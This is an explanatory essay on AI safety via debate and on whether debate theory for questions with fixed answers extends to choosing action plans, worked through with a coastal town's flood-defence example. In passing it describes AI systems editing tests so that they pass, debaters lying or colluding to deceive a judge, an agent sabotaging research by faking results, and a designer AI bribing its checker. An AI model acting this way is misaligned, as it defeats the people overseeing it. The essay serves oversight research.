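# How critique of action plans differs from debate over questions with fixed answers

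## AI safety via debate and what it promises

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to assess unaided. Two AI systems take turns arguing before a judge, who knows less than either of them and decides which one has won. The judge is a person or a model standing in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Most of the theory built on their proposal concerns questions that have a correct answer. Many decisions people want help with are choices between courses of action, and it is much less obvious that the theory covers those.

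### Why people want it

AI systems learn a great deal from scored attempts. The system produces something, some process grades it, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. This works only as well as the grading does. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count numerical answers, machine-checkable proofs and automated tests of code among the reliable signals behind recent progress. With such signals, even very long work can be checked. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the firm's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof runs to roughly 17m lines of code, too many for a person to read, but a program called Lean checked the logic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate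 Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, chose problems for their AI researchers partly because they could use a public benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, to measure whether a fix had worked.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that carries out a research project in the social sciences. The agent makes dozens of defensible choices, and it might also calculate hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then write up whichever looks most surprising. An expert who reads only the finished paper could easily miss this. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a long report on public policy, which people cannot grade well if they do not follow the science or its implications. Researchers call the general problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Mistakes in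 oversight can have serious consequences. Li and colleagues note that AI systems trained in slightly faulty coding environments have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and that some of these systems went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

An obvious remedy is to have a second AI system look for flaws. But a flaw it reports may itself be hard to judge, or the objection may be mistaken, and then someone has to find the flaw in the objection. Irving and colleagues therefore propose continuing the exchange as a full debate, which they compare to the board game Go. A novice shown a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, cannot tell whether the move is good. If a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two play to the end, the novice only has to count the score.

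(The word has a second use in AI research, for methods in which several models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates the two, and "debate" here always means the kind with a judge.)

### How the game runs

In its simplest form the 2018 game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
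3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge's instructions could be as simple as choosing whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The verdicts then serve as the training signal. A single model can play both sides, as Go programs do when they learn by playing themselves, so that neither side is much more capable than the other. After training, the system can give its answer at step 2 and stop, without a debate. The hope is that a system that has learned to expect a capable opponent will give answers that would hold up against one.

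*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) makes this hope precise. The rules of a debate define a game, and they succeed if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Two of the rules differ from those of school debate. Debaters choose their own sides, so none has to defend a claim it can see is false. And a debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, even if it leaves the others unanswered. The second rule lets a short exchange stand in for a long one, because the honest side can go straight to the weakest point. But it works badly for arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, where one bad piece should not defeat the whole argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each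 point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

### The central claim

*AI safety via debate* rests on its central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper does not claim to have proved this and leaves experiments to test whether it is true in any given setting. If the claim holds, the paper's authors also hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, that ordinary training can find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

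The reason to expect honesty to win a debate is that a liar has to make the lie fit everything the judge might look at, while the opponent chooses where the judge looks. Irving and colleagues built a website where people can play a game that shows this. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. Each debater may talk freely but may reveal only one pixel. If the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, the liar has to explain the green and might say it is a blade of grass. But then there should also be green above or below the rectangle, and there isn't. The liar has no explanation left, and the honest player reveals a pixel at the place where they still disagree. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie, though they left the formal experiment for later.

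"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with a machine judge and machine debaters. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters that could see the whole digit took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. One argued for the true label and the other for a false label that it had to declare in advance. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge was 48.2% accurate alone and 85.2% accurate with debate. When the liar did not have to commit to a particular false label, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so much of the benefit comes from requiring that commitment.

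A cautious reader could reasonably give the experiment little weight. The debaters could select pixels but could not misreport them, and they chose each move by testing thousands of sampled continuations on the judge itself. Every image also came with a known label, which gave researchers an answer key for scoring verdicts. The result is some evidence about how weak judges handle selective evidence on questions with known answers, but it doesn't show what happens when the evidence consists of verbal claims.

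The asymmetry can fail in several ways. One debater may be much stronger than the other. The judge may already believe the falsehood and be unwilling to give it up. The liar may know something the opponent cannot find out. A participant in a 2018 online discussion of the paper, also titled *AI Safety via Debate*, gives the example of two rival suppliers pitching to a company. One supplier could claim that its product is made of baby unicorns, and the other, who has never seen the factory, could not prove otherwise. Two AI systems would presumably share their public information, but a debater that had run a long private computation could lie about the result. A dishonest debater might also build an argument too tangled for anyone to find the error.

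### What the theorem proves

Irving and colleagues support the central claim with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a procedure *H* whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial (such as the square or cube) of the question's length, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power.

The judge alone computes *H*(*q*) for a question *q* and can settle the problems that a computer can solve quickly. If one AI system may offer a candidate solution *x* for the judge to check, the answer depends on whether there is an *x* that the judge accepts, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). This covers problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second system may then object with *y*, the first wins if it has some *x* that the judge accepts whatever *y* the opponent produces, written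 ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Every further exchange adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula, and most complexity theorists believe that this widens the range of problems the judge can settle.

If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in the class PSPACE there is a judge of limited computing power who reaches the right answer when both sides play perfectly. PSPACE contains all the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. The proof is short because, by a textbook result, every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of alternating "there exists" and "for all". Such a formula can be read as a debate in which one side chooses the values for "there exists" and the other chooses the values for "for all".

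Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes up to some very large number. The judge can quickly test whether any one number is prime but cannot test them all. The debaters, whom the paper calls Alice and Bob, can settle the count as follows, shown here with a range small enough to follow by hand.

There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to seven. She correctly gives four for 0 to 7, but falsely gives three for 8 to 15, which contains only 11 and 13. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it again and gives one prime for 8 to 11 and two for 12 to 15. Bob points to 12 to 15, where the only prime is 13. Alice now gives one for 12 and 13, and one for 14 and 15. Bob points to the last pair, and Alice has to say which of the two is prime.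 She picks 15. The judge finds that 15 is divisible by three, so Alice loses.

Wherever Alice put the error, at least one half would always contain it, as long as her figures added up. For all the numbers below 2<sup>100</sup>, about a million trillion trillion of them, the debate would take 100 halvings. The judge would do some addition and test one number. If Alice had given the correct count at the start, Bob would have had no error to point to.

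The example also shows what the theorem assumes. Bob has to know which half contains the lie, so he must be able to count the primes himself. Li and colleagues stress that the 2018 result is for debaters with unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. The theorem also assumes that the judge can directly settle the last and smallest claim, which here is that 15 is prime. As Irving and colleagues remark, debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

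The same halving works for a simulation, such as one of a physical process over an enormous number of steps. Alice gives the state of the process at the midpoint and the end, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step that the judge can compute. But this works only if each step determines the next. If the process involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible while the whole sequence is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such a process.

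They present this as an analogy and do not expect trained systems to master everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the analogy that the judge's weakness need not, in principle, limit what the judge can supervise.

### Five guarantees and their basis

The debate proposal and the theory that followed it yield five guarantees: the correct answer wins, a short debate is enough, the judge has little work to do, the debaters gain nothing by colluding to deceive the judge, and a debater can win by showing that the question cannot be settled. These guarantees are not equally well established.

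It has been proved that the correct answer wins if the players are perfect and the judge never errs on the final claim. For people and trained systems, this is debate's central conjecture. Li and colleagues give rules that extend the guarantee to debaters with realistic computing power, provided the problem breaks down into parts in a way that tolerates small errors. Suppose the judge would accept a statistical assumption if most of the sound papers in a field supported it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob then has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking a random paper from her two-thirds, and a modest number of repetitions makes detection nearly certain. If Alice claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single error overturns her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all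 50 to rule one out. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which is a stronger result than an equilibrium. The proof still treats the human judge's answers to the small claims as correct by definition.

The case for short debates is that a full argument is a tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single branch. If strong opponents chose the branch, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree. The theorem makes this exact for perfect play, but its "short" means polynomially many steps, which could be far more than a person would sit through. Whether debates in ordinary language settle within a few statements is a conjecture that researchers can test by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement and seeing whether it is still changing. Short debates could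 also be biased towards qualities that are easy to argue about. A commenter in the 2018 discussion gave the example of two AI systems competing to write software. If they cannot explain a good architecture in a few sentences, they will compete on size and speed instead. Irving agreed that the bias is real, and added that one could equally call it a bias towards answers people can be confident of.

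The judge's light workload has the firmest mathematical support. In the 2018 theorem, the judge already needs only modest computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 23 bits. The debaters may still have to write a very long transcript, and the proof again assumes that they have unlimited computing power. The number of bits is also a fair measure of the judge's effort when the step is a logical operation, but a poor one when it is a judgement about people. Irving and colleagues also suggest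 saving human effort in everyday training by having a model that has learned to predict human verdicts judge most of the debates.

The guarantee against joint deception comes from the rule that one side wins exactly what the other loses, so the two cannot both gain by colluding. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but decided that this would make matters worse, since nobody has an independent test of honesty and the pair could agree on lies that sound consistent. Human markets show that the rule can be fragile. The discussion of the two suppliers includes the worry that letting each see the other's pitch might help them raise prices together. A very capable system might also hack the debate environment so that both sides win every time. The rule also removes only the reward for conspiring, so both debaters could still open with the same slightly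 wrong answer. One of them would then gain by disagreeing only if it could persuade the judge of the error, so the guarantee again depends on the central claim.

The last guarantee, that a debater can win by showing that a question cannot be settled, depends on what the judge is told to reward. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and then successfully defends the admission. Their example is a long board game in a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice says that the outcome depends on play beyond that limit. The two then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If she lasts 100 moves, she has successfully defended her claim. With human judges, the right balance has to be guessed. If the judge rewards admissions of ignorance too generously, every debater will plead ignorance about everything. People would at least notice that,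 but they might not notice when a debater wins with a confident answer after it should have admitted ignorance.

### From questions to plans

A plan is a proposed course of action that someone accepts or rejects before anyone carries it out. A critic is an AI system or a person whose task is to find what is wrong with the plan. Irving and colleagues intended debate to cover plans too, but they spend only a few lines on them. One of their sample questions is whether to interview a job candidate, and for a system that acts step by step, such as a robot, they propose one debate per action. Their theorem and their experiment with digits concern questions with correct answers, as do the proofs of Li and colleagues and of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so applying any of these results to plans would extend them.

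To see what the extension involves, suppose a coastal town has $40m, enough either to build a sea wall or to buy out the 200 homes most at risk and move their owners elsewhere. The chance of a major flood in the next 30 years is 30%. With the wall, a major flood does $100m of damage if the wall fails and none if it holds. With the buyout, it does $10m of damage to what remains. Two AI systems debate the choice, with the town council as judge, and they agree on every figure except one. The debater for the buyout says that this type of wall fails in 20% of major floods, while the debater for the wall says 5%.

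The expected loss after a buyout is 30% of $10m, or $3m. With the wall it is 30% of the failure rate times $100m, which is $6m if the wall fails in 20% of floods and $1.5m if it fails in 5%. The two plans cost the same, so their cost doesn't affect the comparison. The expected losses are equal when the wall fails in 10% of floods, so on these figures the town should buy the homes if the true rate is higher and build the wall if it is lower.

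So far, debate has reduced a sprawling decision to one number, as its proponents would want. But the decision resembles counting primes less than it seems to, for four reasons. First, the town will see how the plan it chooses turns out, but never how the rejected plan would have. Second, the residents want different things, and a family that would rather risk a flood than leave its street is not mistaken. Third, the council has to rank two options, so a flaw in the wall doesn't settle the choice until someone weighs it against the flaws of the buyout. Fourth, the final claim is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if the town chooses a given plan. The council can't check it on the day of the vote the way it could check whether 15 is prime.

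## The view that choosing a plan is one more question

A defender of debate can grant all four differences and still treat the town's decision as an ordinary question. The council can put "Should we build the sea wall?" to two debaters just as it can put "Is this proof correct?" Suppose there is a fact about which plan the council would choose if it heard every relevant argument and had unlimited time to weigh them. Then the question has a correct answer, and a debate is a way to reach it with less time and effort. On this view the theory already covers plans, as long as the judge's considered preferences settle which plan is best.

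From the start, Irving and colleagues seem to have treated choosing a plan as one more question. They introduce debate as a game about "a question or proposed action" and give the same rules for both. To explain why short debates can work, they use the example of choosing a plan for where to go on vacation.

### Alaska or Bali

Alice suggests Alaska. If nobody answers her, the person asking can't tell whether a better place exists. So Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, and the person now prefers it. Alice replies that the person can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

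The judge's preference may flip with each of these statements, so the debate doesn't end when the judge feels sure. After Bob's opening, the judge may have been certain about Bali because they had forgotten the passport. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

The debaters follow one line of argument, so most of what bears on the choice never comes up, such as Bali's nicer beaches, Alaska's pleasantly warm summers, and the fact that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. They also can't change their proposals halfway. If Alice switched to Hawaii after Bali was proposed, she would lose, even if Hawaii were better than both, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. This rule would be odd in a conversation between friends, but it is meant for training. A debater that keeps losing this way should learn to open with Hawaii.

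### Why two statements can be enough

Irving and colleagues claim that if the judge can rank any two plans, such as travel destinations, a debate of two statements finds the best one. Alice names a plan *x*, and Bob names a plan *y*. Bob wins if the judge ranks *y* above *x*, and Alice wins otherwise. If some rival beats *x*, a perfect Bob names it and wins. If no rival beats *x*, Alice wins whatever Bob names. So against a perfect Bob, Alice wins only if she names a plan that no rival beats, and a perfect Alice does so. This has the form ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) from the 2018 theorem, where *H* is now the judge's comparison. The result applies directly to plans, so it doesn't need to be extended from questions with an answer key.

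The saving can be very large. With 1,000 destinations, a person working alone would need 999 comparisons to find the best one by a knockout, and 499,500 to compare every pair. In the debate the judge makes a single comparison, because the debaters have done the searching. Irving and colleagues contrast this with amplification, a related method in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for an AI system to answer. There the number of levels of splitting has to grow with the logarithm of the number of destinations, so 1,000 of them would take about ten levels, while the debate still takes two statements. (The advantage disappears, they add, if developers train the system that asks the subquestions to act as an opponent of the system that answers them.)

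A town council would also never have to draw up a list of options, an advantage not counted in the arithmetic. If Alice proposes the wall, Bob can answer with the buyout or with a third plan that no councillor had thought of.

The result makes strong assumptions about the judge, though. The judge must be able to rank every pair of plans, because otherwise Alice could win with a plan that is merely hard to compare with its rivals. The rankings must also be consistent, because a judge whose preferences go in a circle has no best plan.

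The rankings also have to be the ones the judge would give after hearing the best arguments. A judge who forgets about the passport will rank Bali first, and a two-statement debate, played perfectly, will then choose Bali even if no passport can arrive in time. To avoid this, "*y* beats *x*" can mean that the judge would prefer *y* after both sides had made their best case, and the derivation still works. But the judge then has to reach the right ranking through an exchange of arguments, so the result depends on debate's central claim.

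This view also assumes that Bob can think of a better plan when one exists. When Alice miscounts primes, he only has to find an error in figures she has already stated, but when she proposes a mediocre vacation, he has to come up with a better one himself. If both debaters are copies of a model that never thinks of Hawaii, Alaska can win, and the transcript will not show that anything went wrong.

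### One debate per action

People usually choose a vacation once, but a system that operates a robot makes a long series of choices and can't settle the later ones until it sees the results of the earlier ones. Irving and colleagues therefore propose a separate debate for each action. If an AI system managed the building of the sea wall, it might propose test drilling, and two debaters would argue over whether that was the right first step. If the crew then drilled and found sand, both debaters would know this when they debated the foundations. As with questions, the debates are needed only in training.

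This suits the view well, because one long plan becomes a series of short questions, each asked with the latest facts. Irving and colleagues point out that the best way to play stays the same even if the debaters remember earlier debates. Each debate is still a game in which one side wins what the other loses, so neither side gains by giving way in one debate in return for a favour in a later one.

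They also cover plans that are too long for the judge to read. Each debater submits a whole plan at the start and then reveals only small parts of either plan. If Bob's hundred-page plan contains something dangerous, Alice can point to that passage while most of the plan stays hidden.

However, splitting a plan into actions doesn't remove the need to look ahead. Test drilling is worth paying for only if the system will use the results well. Go players can settle a dispute about a move by playing on, but debaters arguing about a wall would have to simulate what happens next, and much of that depends on chance.

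### Plausible at every step

The halving method fails for simulations that involve chance. Suppose the cost of the wall depends on the price of steel, which is equally likely to rise or fall each month for 30 months. Alice wants the council to think the wall is unaffordable, so she presents a history in which the price rises every month. Bob has to point to a false step, but a judge who checks any single month will find nothing wrong, because a rise was as likely as a fall. Yet the chance of 30 rises in a row is about one in a billion.

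In this simple case Bob has a good reply. He can count the rises and say that a typical history has about 15. Irving and colleagues agree that an honest debater can sometimes expose a misleading history by finding a measure that behaves implausibly over the whole history, but they don't believe such a measure always exists. Bob could also present another history, equally plausible month by month, in which the price falls and the wall is cheap. That would be evidence that a single history can't settle the question. But a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a fair history.

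A third option is to fix all the random outcomes in advance and make them part of the question. The theorem then holds, since nothing is left to chance. But the debaters would have to learn how one particular set of random draws plays out, and Irving and colleagues think practical systems probably couldn't do this, especially in a chaotic environment.

Noise also makes honest debates longer. The value of a plan is usually an average over many possible futures, and the natural way to debate an average is to repeatedly split those futures in half, which takes about 20 rounds for a million futures. In each round, the debaters have to work out averages for groups of futures and describe the groups in a way the judge can understand.

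### Doubly-efficient debate

Five years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offered a way to handle chance and dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Its protocols are efficient for both the debater and the judge. The honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge consults people a fixed number of times, however long the disputed work is.

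They model human judgment as a source that anyone in the game can query. It takes a yes-or-no question and answers yes with some probability, since people disagree with one another. It can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. During training, the debaters predict what people would say instead of consulting them, so only the judge's queries take human time.

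The other ingredient is cross-examination, an idea from earlier work on debate. A debater can question a separate copy of its opponent that can't communicate with the original. This is easy with language models, because one can query the same model with the earlier messages deleted. A dishonest debater then has to keep its story consistent across the copies.

Alice says that a long piece of work, done properly, would probably end in "yes". Bob disagrees, and they go through the work step by step.

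1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out as "yes".
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from an isolated copy of the other. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the step comes out as "yes". Otherwise it comes out as "no".
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to the human source many times. Alice wins if the share of "yes" answers is close enough to her figure, and loses if it isn't.
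5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step decides it.

The sum in the second step is random as long as either number is random, so neither debater can choose the noise. In the steel price example, Alice has to give a 50% chance of a rise each month and accept the random result. She would get 30 rises about once in a billion debates. If she says 90% instead, Bob stops her, and a check on that one month shows that her probability is wrong. This fully solves the problem of plausible steps adding up to an improbable whole, provided that the judge can check the probability for a single step.

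The proof works only if small errors in the answers don't change the result much. Suppose the work has 1,000 steps and Alice shades each probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The judge would need roughly a million answers to notice this at any one step, but over the whole debate the shading could add up to a different verdict. More exactly, there must be a number *K* such that if no answer's probability shifts by more than some amount, the probability of the final result shifts by less than *K* times that amount. If *K* is 2, an error of one percentage point in every answer moves the probability of the result by less than two points.

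Any piece of work meets this condition if *K* can be as large as the number of steps. But the number of human answers grows with the square of *K*, so the method saves effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. If *K* stays fixed, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. The number of answers is then fixed too, but it can still be large. With *K* equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol have the judge collect about 20 million answers for the disputed step. The proof only requires that this number be constant, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer answers.

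Whether the town's decision meets the condition depends on how far the wall's true failure rate is from 10%, where the two plans break even. If the true rate is 20%, an error of two points leaves the buyout ahead. If it is 11%, the same error can reverse the choice.

Later protocols keep a similar requirement, called stability, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats as critical to whether training by debate can succeed. Li and colleagues consider the requirement natural because they think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments at every step yet collapses if one piece of evidence changes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, agree that a conclusion means little if a few mistaken human answers can overturn it. They suggest that people can often make a task less sensitive to such mistakes by rephrasing a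 question or taking the majority answer from several people.

But Chen and colleagues also think debate's requirements may be unrealistic, because it needs two AI systems of equal ability with proper incentives to oppose each other, and one of them has to be truthful. They prove that if a result still holds when a small share of the answers are wrong, a single AI system can convince a judge who spot-checks it, with no opponent. So the condition that makes debate work for noisy judgments might also make it unnecessary. I think an opponent is still useful for plans, because their proof covers a computation specified in advance, and a single AI system has no opponent to propose a better plan.

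### A plan as something to verify

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their protocol with a researcher studying whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher's plan is to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results with a specified statistical model. Alice carries out the plan and shows her reasons at every step. At one point she discards a study, giving a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, and the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if roughly three-quarters of them see the flaw, so if raters tend to misjudge such studies, her estimate has to reflect their mistakes.

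In a second version, the researcher asks only the question, and Alice has to devise a plan, justify each step and then carry out the plan. Complexity theorists would call her plan a witness, a proposed solution that someone else can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such problems arguably the most important for safety, because they include cases where an AI system proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired outcome. Their theorem also applies to this version. If people could verify the whole argument given enough time, a judge who hears a debate needs to check only a fixed number of the argument's steps.

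This is the best formal support for treating a plan as one more question, but it has limits. People must be able, in principle, to verify the argument for the plan by reading all of it. That is plausible for a review of caffeine studies, where a reader can judge the work from its steps. It is less plausible for a sea wall, where the argument includes a claim about how concrete will behave over 30 years. The theorem also certifies only that a plan passes some test, not that it beats the alternatives. The vacation game does compare plans, but it has no such proof for debaters with limited computing power.

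Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise two of the limits themselves. They assume that debaters can predict human judgments very accurately on any query, which may overestimate AI systems. They also leave open what happens if human judgments are wrong, rather than just noisy, on some set of questions.

### From correct answers to acceptable behaviour

Debate could make an AI system answer questions correctly without making it behave acceptably. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take people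 a week or two. It then sends out a paper, and the data centre is reset to its starting state.

The sketch turns actions into questions. While the agent works, debaters argue over questions such as "is this the right next action for answering this research question?" This is one debate per action, but the debates continue after training and the developers keep retraining the agent on the verdicts.

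The argument rests on four claims. The first is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to optimally. The second is that an agent that plays this way answers correctly in all but a small fraction of cases. The third is that this fraction stays small while the agent is in use. The fourth is that errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome. Only the fourth is about outcomes, so the argument needs it to get from correct answers to acceptable behaviour.

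Buhl and colleagues support it by counting. They assume that each error does as much harm as the set-up allows and that all the errors may serve a single scheme, then ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research. For example, using invented figures, an agent that takes 2,000 actions in a run and gets 0.5% of them wrong takes ten bad actions on average. The company is probably safe if a convincing fake takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes five. Resetting the data centre between runs matters because otherwise the errors from five runs could add up to 50. Buhl and colleagues concede that separate runs might still coordinate without exchanging messages, since the same underlying system is behind all of them.

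They also have to say what "correct" means when there is no answer key. Their standard is an imaginary process that would produce every possible argument and counterargument and have human judges, or models of them, rule on every path through the tree. This process is too large to run, but debate is supposed to give the same results from a single path. Applied to actions, the standard says that the right next action is the one people would endorse if they could hear every argument and counterargument, which is essentially the defender's original position.

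The standard can then be no better than the people it relies on. Buhl and colleagues assume that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up in debates. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones, such as a tendency to favor emotional appeals, will not. Researchers could measure such errors in mathematics, where they can check the answers, but people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly elsewhere, and nobody knows how small the errors need to be. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the case. They limit the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgments, which would rule out the town's decision because it depends partly on what the residents value.

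The institute (UK AISI) also published the sketch as a forum post, where one commenter worried that judges would face questions so unfamiliar that their answers would stop meaning much. One of the authors replied that debaters could argue that a question lies outside the range where human judgment is trustworthy. He compared human judgment to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but useful to people who know the energies and distances at which it has been tested. This approach would leave some questions unanswered, including ones the AI systems could answer themselves, but he thought people could probably accept that unless they were in a contest that only perfect answers could win.

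### Why single errors have to be tolerable

The safety case covers only "low-stakes" settings, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. The definition comes from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal. A setting is low-stakes if the most damage a single decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before its next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose that an AI system schedules repairs to the town's pumps, a bad decision costs at most $1,000, and the developers retrain the system after every 100 decisions. Then the town can lose at most $100,000 before the training starts to correct the problem, which is 0.25% of a $40m budget. The sea wall is a single decision that commits the whole $40m, and retraining the adviser afterwards won't bring the money back.

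High stakes undermine two of the four claims. If one error is enough to cause a disaster, a low error rate doesn't rule one out. Developers can also no longer keep the error rate low by retraining on mistakes, because the first mistake may be the disaster. An AI system could behave well throughout training but differently when the stakes are high. Buhl and colleagues suggest correcting the system on many candidate actions before it carries any of them out. They think this might keep the error rate steady but would only partly repair the claim about outcomes.

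The newer protocol of Li and colleagues seems to help here. The safety case relies on an earlier kind of guarantee, that debaters are honest on all but a small fraction of questions, whereas the newer guarantee holds for each question. But a system can fail to follow its best strategy, so a town that decides only once could still be unlucky.

Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not that strong with current techniques and that the most dangerous systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings. One of them wrote in the forum discussion that the claim about outcomes is the weakest part of the sketch. They hope that early systems, kept under careful conditions, could do research that makes later systems safer.

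Another commenter thought that debate couldn't settle the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy the next version of an AI system, adopt a new form of governance or release a technology. The commenter believed that answering these questions would require simulating the world, including the AI system giving the answer, and that no shortcut could predict a system that complex. Even if neither side was deceptive, the commenter found it very hard to see how a debate could come close to proving such an answer right.

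## The view that judges cannot foresee what a plan will do

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, had earlier made a broader version of that commenter's complaint. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that an AI system much more capable than people would kill everyone. One is that people can't tell by inspecting such a system's plan whether its consequences will be good. If he is right, a judge may be unable to foresee what the plan would do, even after hearing a debate over it.

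### Why reading a plan may not be enough

A plan's effects depend on how the real world responds when someone carries it out, and nobody fully understands the real world. Predicting those effects is harder when the plan comes from a more capable AI system. The system considers options that people would never think of, so they can't go through the alternatives themselves, and its plans may depend on facts people don't know. Yudkowsky compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study the whole design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

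Yudkowsky concludes that people can't check the plans they most want from a powerful AI system. He argues that if they can work out every effect of a plan before anyone acts on it, the system that wrote it is weaker than they are in that field. If the plan achieves something they couldn't have achieved themselves, it uses knowledge they lack. He applies this to "pivotal acts", single large actions that would stop anyone else from building a lethal AI system. He thinks no plan for such an act exists that people could check first and then safely carry out.

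The effects of the town's wall are relatively easy to predict, because engineers have long experience with walls. Suppose instead that an AI system proposes to protect the coast with a reef of engineered shellfish for $5m. The council can follow every step of the written plan but may still be unable to predict whether the shellfish will stay where the town puts them. That depends on currents, predators and genetics, and perhaps nobody understands all three well enough to say.

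In a debate, the judge doesn't have to foresee a plan's effects alone, because the opponent can foresee them. If one debater knows enough about currents to design a reef, a second copy of the same model knows enough to notice that its shellfish will spread. The judge's difficulty is then deciding, at the end of the debate, which debater is right about the shellfish.

Yudkowsky also doubts that the second system would want to object. He imagines one AI system that designs microscopic machines and another that checks the designs. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through, or it could hide something in the design that will later divide the universe between them. He expects the first kind of deal only between systems beyond human level, because the checker must be able to verify the commitment.

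This is a bigger problem for plans than for questions with fixed answers. Debate is zero-sum only in what the debaters get from the verdict. A verdict about prime numbers gives them nothing else, but an accepted plan changes the world and could reward them both.

### Clients who can't recognise an expert

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, puts more weight on the judge's ignorance than on the world's complexity. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) discusses having AI systems do the research meant to make AI safe. It opens with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't get the client to see that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI system for work they couldn't do themselves will be in the client's position.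 They may get something that looks right but has hidden faults, and because they won't know that it has failed, they can't improve it by trial and error.

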